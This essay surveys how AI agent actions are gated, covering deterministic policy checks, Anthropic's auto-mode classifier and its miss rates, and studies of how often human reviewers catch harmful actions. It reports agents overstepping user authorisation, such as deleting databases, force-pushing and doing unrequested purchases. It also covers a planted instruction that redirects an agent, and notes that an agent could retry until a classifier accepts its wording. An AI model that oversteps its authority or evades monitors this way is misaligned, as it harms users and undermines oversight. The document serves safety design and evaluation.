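Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate. When they removed gates one at a time from a set of five, removing this one lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. A 2-point drop is hard to reconcile with their claim that this gate produced almost all of the gain.

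The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. Like the cancellation gate, it is deterministic, so it will repeat those mistakes whenever the same situation arises. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, so the gates might do worse on new tasks.

These gates fail open. If a gate's code crashes, the software records the error and allows the action. This is reasonable in an experiment because it keeps bugs from blocking valid actions. At a real airline, a wrong cancellation could lose a passenger the last seat on a flight, while a refusal would usually mean waiting for an employee, so the cancellation gate should fail closed. The software also allows any action that no gate covers, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing anything that no rule permits.

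Correctly blocking an action doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete its task. On one task, the small model kept triggering the same gate and failed all five runs. Gates also add little when the tools already enforce the policy. In a simulated shop with such tools, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 when gates were added, largely because a bug in the gates blocked requests that the agent had already corrected. A company that controls its own tools may do better to build the policy into them.

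### Attaching the check to the action

A correct rule can still fail if the software applies it at the wrong point. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 simulated banking tasks. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, and the researchers enforced this rule in two ways.

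One version divided the conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification and execution. Ordinary code determined the current phase and checked for a verified identity before the execution phase, but it did not check individual writes (tool calls that change data). The identity check relied on the recorded phase, so if that phase was wrong, the agent could change an account without verifying anyone.

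The other version had no phases. It intercepted every write and refused it until the tool that records a successful identity check had run. The results for one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, were:

| Version | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Check on the phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on each write | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

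With the check on each write, none of the 467 writes took place before verification. A working hard constraint should achieve this by design, so the result mainly confirms that the code worked. Even without a gate, only four of 93 tasks had an unauthorised write, so there was little to prevent. Task success did not fall with the check on each write, which is more informative. The phase-based version, which also restricted the tools the agent could use in each phase, more than halved task success. The check on each write led to longer runs, which more than doubled the cost per task.

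Lim and colleagues also tried giving agents more detailed written instructions. With them, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, made an unauthorised write in 15.6 per cent of tasks, down from 41.7 per cent, but its task success also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 per cent.

The gate depends on what the verification tool records. If a bank's tool recorded every customer as verified without comparing their answers with the bank's files, an agent could pass the gate just by calling the tool.

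### Checking shell commands

A shell command has no single database to check against, but a program can test whether the command is valid. Althoubi, who also showed how a code edit can silently land in the wrong place, tested 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. A fifth were valid, and the rest were split equally among commands for programs that didn't exist, commands with broken syntax, commands with invalid long options, and commands with invalid short options.

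The checker uses the shell to test whether the command can be parsed, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. Together, these checks caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. A check typically took about 2.5 milliseconds once the checker had read the help text.

All the false alarms came from the options check, because help text is often incomplete or hard for a program to read. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. The share was half because Althoubi's test divided the invalid commands into four equal groups, and those two checks catch everything in two of them. In real use, the share would depend on which mistakes agents make.

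Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail the two exact checks and only warning about a suspicious option. He also reduced the false alarms to 7.0 per cent by ignoring options with a single dash followed by several letters, which are often ambiguous. The checks still caught as many invalid commands, but only because the test contained no invalid options of that form.

These checks can save an agent time, but they do little to prevent serious damage. Many invalid commands would fail with an error message anyway. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, as is a command that deletes a home directory.

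### Gates that use a model's judgement

"Don't delete anything the user didn't ask you to delete" is a sensible rule, but applying it means interpreting the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives this job to a separate model in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a further check. So do actions that the user has permitted with a narrow rule.
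2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them in version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. Its first answer is a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
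5. After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block.

Auto mode ignores broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because an agent could use them to avoid the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments, so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action, and the tool results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without the results, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent read from one it made up. In a case like Gupta's, it would not receive the result showing that the new folder didn't exist. It is better suited to the PocketOS case, since the default rules cover mass deletion of cloud storage and searching for usable credentials.

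Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees and found that it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier let through 17 per cent of these, or about nine. The classifier's quick first answer alone would have let through 6.6 per cent, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions.

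In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project. A database lookup can't settle this kind of question, so some errors are probably unavoidable.

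In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several additions:

- **Hard denials:** the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
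- **Unsaved work:** before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, the classifier receives the project's current status.
- **Destination:** before code leaves the computer, the system checks whether the receiving project is public, private or trusted.

The last two give the classifier facts about the current state, which makes it more like the airline gates. The hard denials apply regardless of consent, but they still depend on a model recognising that an action would leak a secret. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Blocking network access to all but a few approved addresses would not require a model to recognise the leak.

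After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, it stops. Without this limit, an agent could keep retrying and might eventually find a wording that the classifier accepts.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It also reported a comparison with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Outside firms did some of the testing, including Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

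A model can get even a narrow question wrong, such as whether a computer is ready for the next step of an automated procedure. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on this check in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*. They ran working procedures from unexpected starting points, which produced 24 steps that the check should have blocked. One model let through 6 of them and another let through 17. The stricter model also wrongly interrupted between 9.4 and 25.0 per cent of correct runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 8.4 per cent for the other. A developer who changes the model behind such a check should therefore measure both error rates again.

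### Proposals for "execution finality"

Some designs published in 2026 under the name "execution finality" would require a separate approval for every consequential action. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft, describes one of them. An Internet-Draft is not a standard but a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

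Suppose an agent proposes a refund of $50. In this design:

1. A protected component checks the refund against the company's policy.
2. If the refund passes, the component issues an approval tied to the exact tool, amount and destination.
3. A second component, placed where the payment takes effect, checks that the approval matches the refund, that nobody has used it and that the policy hasn't changed since.
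4. It marks the approval as used and releases the payment.

If someone changes the amount to $5,000 after step 2, the approval no longer matches and the payment stops. The design also fails closed. These are sound ways to handle stale checks, and they resemble the fencing tokens that protect shared files.

The draft reports that a software version passed all 58 of its tests and took a median of 0.39 milliseconds to process an action. The tests show that the code follows the specification in the cases that Das chose. These cases include changed amounts, expired approvals and 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, of which only one succeeded. But the draft reports no trial with a working agent, so it does not show how often the software wrongly permits or blocks actions, or how it affects task success.

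The timing excludes network delays and comes from ordinary Python code, although the proposal is for protection built into hardware. Das acknowledges both limits. He also notes that the software marks an approval as used before the action runs, so a crash in between can leave it unclear whether the payment went through. Patents are pending on parts of the design, and a company should look into them before adopting it.

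Lim and colleagues' check on each write is much simpler, and they measured its effect on violations, task success and cost, so it is the better-supported choice for now. Das's approvals may be worth adding where an action could change between the check and its execution, but they still need testing with real agents.

### Rules that a check on state can't enforce

A deterministic gate can enforce a rule only if the tool call and the recorded state contain the answer. Reddy and colleagues exclude policies that require someone to resolve an ambiguity, interpret the law or use judgement. A designer can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a gate can check:

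| Original rule | Why the state doesn't settle it | What a gate could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the ticket if the customer is ill | The database doesn't record illness | An employee has accepted a medical certificate for this reservation |
| Delete only the branches the user meant | "Clean up old branches" doesn't name any | The user has confirmed a list, and this branch is on it |
| Don't run harmful code | Nobody can reliably predict everything a program will do | The program will run in an isolated copy with no access to production |
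| Offer fair compensation | People disagree about what is fair | The amount is within a set limit |

In the first two examples, a person still makes the judgement, but before the action, and the gate checks the record of that decision. This check may not match the original rule exactly. For example, an offer of $20 can be within the limit and still be unfair.

A gate also can't make an agent act. If an airline's policy requires the agent to tell customers about a refund they are owed, an agent that never mentions it breaks the rule without making a tool call that the gate could block. The designer can make a later action depend on the notice, for example by having the gate refuse to close the case until the log shows that the agent sent it. The agent may never try to close the case, so the airline also needs an alarm for cases that stay open too long.

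## How often human reviewers catch a bad action

A gate that relies on an employee's approval blocks a bad action only if the employee refuses it. Some laws also require people to oversee automated systems, which works only if the overseer notices when something is wrong. Several studies from 2026 measured how often reviewers refuse an AI agent's harmful or unrequested actions. The rates range from 14 to 76 per cent, so human approval of every action offers little assurance unless the conditions of the review are known.

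### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic ran the largest of these studies before it made auto mode, its automated check on an agent's actions, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

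The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

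Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent), only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. This may be because commands that a model classes as harmless often look harmless to people too.

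The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Part of the drop could come from differences between those people, since someone who clicks quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

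The testers were working with practice files, not their own projects, and lost nothing by approving a deletion, so real owners may read more carefully. However, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. It did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the study compares false permits but not false blocks.

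Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate may not mean that users are careless. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

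### Lay people supervising everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better result for people with no professional software background. The 113 participants each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

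One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40.3 per cent) and refused the rest. They also refused about 6 per cent of the necessary actions.

The average does not show how widely approval varied between actions. In this group, 88 per cent approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21 per cent approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group stopped 68 per cent of the other actions. Yan measured whether actions stayed within the request, not whether they caused harm, so approving the call counts as a mistake even though many people would welcome it. That mistake is much less serious than approving a command that wipes a disk.

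For a second group of 44 participants, a model reviewed each action first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants still approved those seven 46.1 per cent of the time.

Before the day began, the 35 people in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group did worst, stopping 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40 per cent. Yan added people to the group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

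Participants approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions to human review. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and "never" rules, which are hard constraints, blocked 31. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping a necessary one, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants didn't know what the assistant would try, so keeping the choice open probably seemed prudent.

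It isn't clear why this group approved more when asked. Each prompt went only to people who had chosen "ask" for that category, so they may already have been more open to such actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Anthropic's professional testers stopped 14 per cent of bad actions and Yan's lay participants stopped about 60 per cent, so expertise can't explain the gap. Session length explains some of it at most. Yan's participants made no more than 18 decisions, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 per cent even early in a session.

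A larger part may come from how common bad actions were: 7 in 18 for Yan, against one in a whole session for Anthropic. Suppose a reviewer stops 60 per cent of bad actions and wrongly refuses 6 per cent of good ones, roughly as Yan's first group did. With 7 bad actions in 18, the reviewer is right in:

*(7 × 0.6) / (7 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.06) ≈ 86 per cent of refusals*

If only one action in 100 is bad, the same reviewer is right in:

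*(1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 99 × 0.06) ≈ 9 per cent of refusals*

In the second case, nine out of ten refusals interrupt the work needlessly. A reviewer who notices this will refuse less often and miss more bad actions. Bad actions are rare in most real work, so Anthropic's setting is probably closer to everyday use in this respect.

The reviewers' attention also differed. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers saw the prompts while doing other work. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, but Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

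### Prompts that state the consequences

The wording of prompts is the easiest of these conditions for a designer to change, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly. Its scenarios include actions that look fine in isolation. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but a planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

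The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them bad.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with its file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
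| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt showed the user's original instruction at the top. Below it was a single statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The prompt linked to the events behind the statement but didn't include a verdict.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced bad approvals by another 8 points, but the adjusted estimate ranges from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the rearrangement may have had no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either arrangement.

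Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median time per decision, 100 decisions take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest prompt. People who see one bad request in hundreds probably won't keep reading that carefully. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the prompts again with fewer bad requests.

They also connected the monitor that supplies these facts to a gate that blocks actions without human review. In simulated attacks on two small models, the gate reduced the number of runs in which an unauthorised action took effect from 110 to 13 out of 240. Completed harmless runs fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. The monitor needs a full record of what the agent has done, and it missed far more when parts were absent. When the record is complete, the system can often use the facts that help a reviewer to block an action automatically.

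### Habituation and automation bias

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation, and it is one explanation for the fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes instead of checking it independently. Unlike habituation, automation bias can affect even the first decision.

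Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in 11,429 real code reviews by 400 people over about seven months. Each person had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Reviewers also commented less often on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose the most tended to cut their comments the most.

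Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code with fewer comments because the code got better, in which case they were right to do so. All four of the main agents received updates during the period. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so the study shows that scrutiny changed but not that more bad code got through. Some of the evidence suggests habituation, because the rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. But only about half of the reviewers became more likely to approve the agents' changes, and 28 per cent became less likely.

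Workload can have the same effect as habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that infers a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent permissions.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on automation bias. In the study, 36 people worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the built-in tests didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 mistakes (39 per cent), even though the instructions had explained that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

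Asking reviewers how sure they were wouldn't have helped much, because in 34 of the 43 misses the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, although fixing a mistake itself takes time.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes when the task just before had an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

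The benefits of skill and feedback may last longer. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent mistakes and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share fixed also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice could account for some of that rise, but reviewers who never learn what they missed have little chance to improve.

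### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Financial firms relied on human approval long before AI agents existed, and two errors at Citigroup show how it fails even with trained staff and real money. The first happened at its London trading arm on 2 May 2022, a public holiday. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. This created an order to sell 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

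The trader then checked the value on the screen, as a careful person should. The software normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead:

*58,000,000 × −1 = −58,000,000*

The trader expected to see 58 million, saw it with a minus sign and carried on. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total. The trader found a match only because the false record happened to contain the number they had typed.

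A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Most were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of those with one click. One of them concerned a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but it said only that the software couldn't find the basket's value. The PRA, which regulates the firm's financial soundness, wrote in its *Final Notice* (2024) on the same error that traders could easily click through these pop-ups.

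The same pop-up also listed the orders that had hit a hard block, which the trader could not release. Limits on the value and number of shares in any one stock blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion. The software then showed a final confirmation with the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Displaying the value did not stop the trader, who had just dismissed hundreds of warnings and thought the order was correct.

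Further automatic controls rejected $7 billion of orders, bringing the total stopped before trading to $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that sells gradually over the day. While it sold, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. By the time the trader cancelled everything, 14 minutes after the pop-up, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European indices had briefly dropped, and the firm lost $48 million.

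The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value, and the warnings stopped none of it. But the hard blocks were still badly chosen. Since 2013, the firm's New York desk had blocked any basket above a set value, which was $4 billion in 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire order, and the firm added it there 11 days after the error.

The people monitoring the trades also failed to stop the order. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

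The trader finally caught the error at 9.07 a.m. by looking at a separate system that tracks the firm's risk. The trader expected a position of about plus $1.1 billion and found minus $800 million and growing. That system calculated its figure from the trades themselves, so the missing price feed hadn't corrupted it. Human review worked once the trader checked this independent record, and because the selling was gradual, some of it was still left to cancel.

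### Three approvers and one misunderstanding

Citibank's August 2020 error involved more reviewers. The bank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, equal to the outstanding principal, according to the summary in Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022).

Three people reviewed the payment under the bank's "six-eye" procedure. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes how a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver makes a final review. The payment software sent money out of the bank by default. Staff had to override that default to keep the principal inside, and Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that they did not override it properly. The trial court found that all three people believed changing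 one setting was enough, but the software required them to change three settings.

Adding reviewers works like adding sensors. If each of three people misses 40 per cent of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss:

*0.4³ ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent*

If all three reviewers have learned the same wrong rule, the second and third add no protection for payments where that rule matters. Giving the approver different training or a different screen would help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

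According to the trial court, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Since some money was supposed to leave, the warning was true and looked normal. Including the amount would have made it far more useful, and a gate that compared the outgoing total with the intended $7.8 million would have blocked the payment.

The bank discovered the error the next day, and some lenders returned about $385 million. Others refused, and the trial court let them keep more than $500 million. The Second Circuit overturned that decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), two years after the payment.

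### Where automated checks miss more

Anthropic's 89 per cent came from clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on harder cases, in which the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. For instance, a request to clean up old resources may not specify which ones. The test's 128 requests for routine work on computer systems led to 253 actions that changed something.

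Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that it doesn't send edits inside the project folder to its classifier, and these edits made up more than a third of all actions. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. A stricter setting would have stopped more of the unauthorised actions it examined, but it would also have raised the already high rate of false blocks.

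Ji and colleagues point out that their 81 per cent result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also ran the test in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project and the destination of code. No people took the same test, so it doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better. But the person who made the request has an advantage, because they know which resources they meant.

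Auto mode is weak against hidden harm as well as ambiguity. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 102 tasks in which ordinary-looking commands run programs that contain the harm. In one task, the user asks for a routine database update, and the project's own update script also deletes three tables. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the tasks ended in damage, against 71.6 per cent with no check. The researchers ran the agent and the classifier on other companies' models, so the results apply to auto mode's design rather than the product Anthropic sells.

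A person who sees only the command has the same problem, because the harmful and harmless versions look identical. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each command in a sealed copy of the project first and gave a model a short report of what the command had changed. Damage fell to 7.8 per cent of tasks, and the model blocked only 1.0 per cent of harmless versions, compared with 61.8 per cent without the report. Information about the effect mattered more than how suspicious the reviewer was, much as it did for Hossain's volunteers.

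### New situations, contested purposes and false alarms

People are bad at spotting a rare bad command in a stream of good ones, but they may be better suited to reviewing plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests and 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier. The 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how many rejections were justified, but it shows that users don't approve everything out of habit.

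Some purposes are also open to dispute. Whether an assistant should add $12 travel insurance to a booking depends on the traveller, and about a third of Yan's first group approved it. Counting these approvals as false permits is reasonable when checking whether the agent stayed within its instructions. It is less reasonable when measuring the reviewer's judgement, because the reviewer has the right to change the instructions. A person has to decide what the agent is for before a gate can enforce that decision.

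Human judgement also helps when nobody foresaw the situation. A gate tests the preconditions its designer thought of, but a person can notice that something makes no sense and look for another source of information. Citigroup's trader did this, though only after the trades had begun.

The best-known example is from 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he had doubts about the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. There were no missiles, and the satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

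The arithmetic of rare events was on his side. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night is one in 100,000, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Both figures are invented, but with them the chance that an alarm is real is:

*0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent*

The small number of missiles made a real attack even less likely. An automatic response to the alarm would have been wrong 99 times in 100, and its consequences would have been irreversible.

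Petrov's one success doesn't show how often people judge such alarms correctly. The case is famous because it ended well, and Petrov later said he had been far from certain. The operators at Three Mile Island also overruled an automatic system, and they were wrong. Petrov was also better placed to judge than someone approving an agent's commands, because he knew the system well, alarms were rare, and he could check this one against a separate source. A developer who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon usually has only one line of text to go on and has reason to hurry.

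A gate could also have caught the 1983 error by holding back the warning until ground radar confirmed it. But radar detects missiles later than satellites do, so waiting would have lost the extra minutes the satellites were there to provide. Petrov could weigh that delay against the oddness of a five-missile attack, a case for which the Soviet designers had written no rule.

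## Combining blocks, warnings and people

A designer can have the gate decide every case that a rule can decide and send only the rest to people. This can make supervising an AI agent more like Petrov's job, with fewer requests and better evidence.

### Refuse, allow, then ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this arrangement an approval gate. It sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. For an agent that runs a tyre shop's website, it could work like this:

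1. Compare the action with the deny rules and refuse it if one matches. For example, the agent may never delete the only copy of the customer database.
2. Compare it with the allow rules and run it if one matches. Reading the product list is harmless, and the shop can undo an edit to a draft page because the site keeps every version.
3. Hold anything else, collect the evidence and ask a person.
4. If the person approves, check the preconditions again and run the action.
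5. If nobody answers within an hour, refuse and tell the agent.

The deny rules come first because allow rules tend to be broad. If the shop lets the agent run any command in a test folder, and the folder contains a link to the live database, a command that deletes the database through that link matches both an allow rule and a deny rule. With this order, the gate refuses the command. Step 4 guards against a stale check, because the stock or the prices may have changed while the request was waiting.

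For a price change, the request in step 3 should show the original instruction (10 per cent off winter tyres), the number of products the change would affect (4,100, of which 300 are winter tyres) and the largest price cut. The gate should take these figures from the shop's database, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. I would start with coarse categories and add a rule when the same kind of request keeps getting the same sound answer.

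### When more review makes a system less safe

It is tempting to keep the allow list short and ask a person about everything else. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if the reviewer's attention runs out. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity and then gets worse with each request:

*catch rate = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never below 0.2*

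A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every problem in the first 25. The catch rate then falls to 90 per cent at the 30th request, 50 per cent at the 50th and 20 per cent from the 65th on.

Turan tested this on 125 actions of the kind that coding agents take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk and an AI model scored the others. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was tired. Turan tried different thresholds and found the best one for each capacity:

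| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Accounting for reviewer fatigue changed which policy was best. A separate calculation assumed a perfect reviewer and counted a missed "never run" action as 50 times worse than a needless request. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost every action.

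As Turan says, this result comes from a formula. Nobody measured real reviewers, and a curve that falls with every request will penalise extra requests at some point. The 64 to 72 per cent range is also not a target for ordinary work, because two-thirds of these actions were dangerous. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so more dangerous actions would probably get through than the table shows. But they also recover after a break, which the formula leaves out.

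The labels are also unreliable. When Turan had an AI model rate the actions as three different reviewers, it rated 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one.

The formula suggests two remedies. One is to review the riskiest requests first. In the formula, an extra request does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one, so extra requests at the end could only help. Someone who supervises twenty agents has a queue to sort, but a single agent usually needs an answer before its next step, so there is nothing to sort. The other remedy is to add deny rules. Turan's guard could only allow or ask, so the 31 actions that should never run took up the reviewer's attention along with the rest. Deny rules would have missed some of those actions, because the set included disguised commands.

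### An example with a falling catch rate

A simpler case shows where the best point comes from. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 10 are bad, and the gate ranks them by risk. The reviewer's catch rate depends on the number of requests that day:

*catch rate = 90% − 0.4% × number of requests*

| Riskiest actions sent | Bad actions among them | Catch rate | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
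| 20 | 5 | 82% | 4.1 |
| 50 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

If the reviewer is sent 100 requests instead of 50, they see one more bad action but miss more of the other eight. Sending every request is worse than sending 20.

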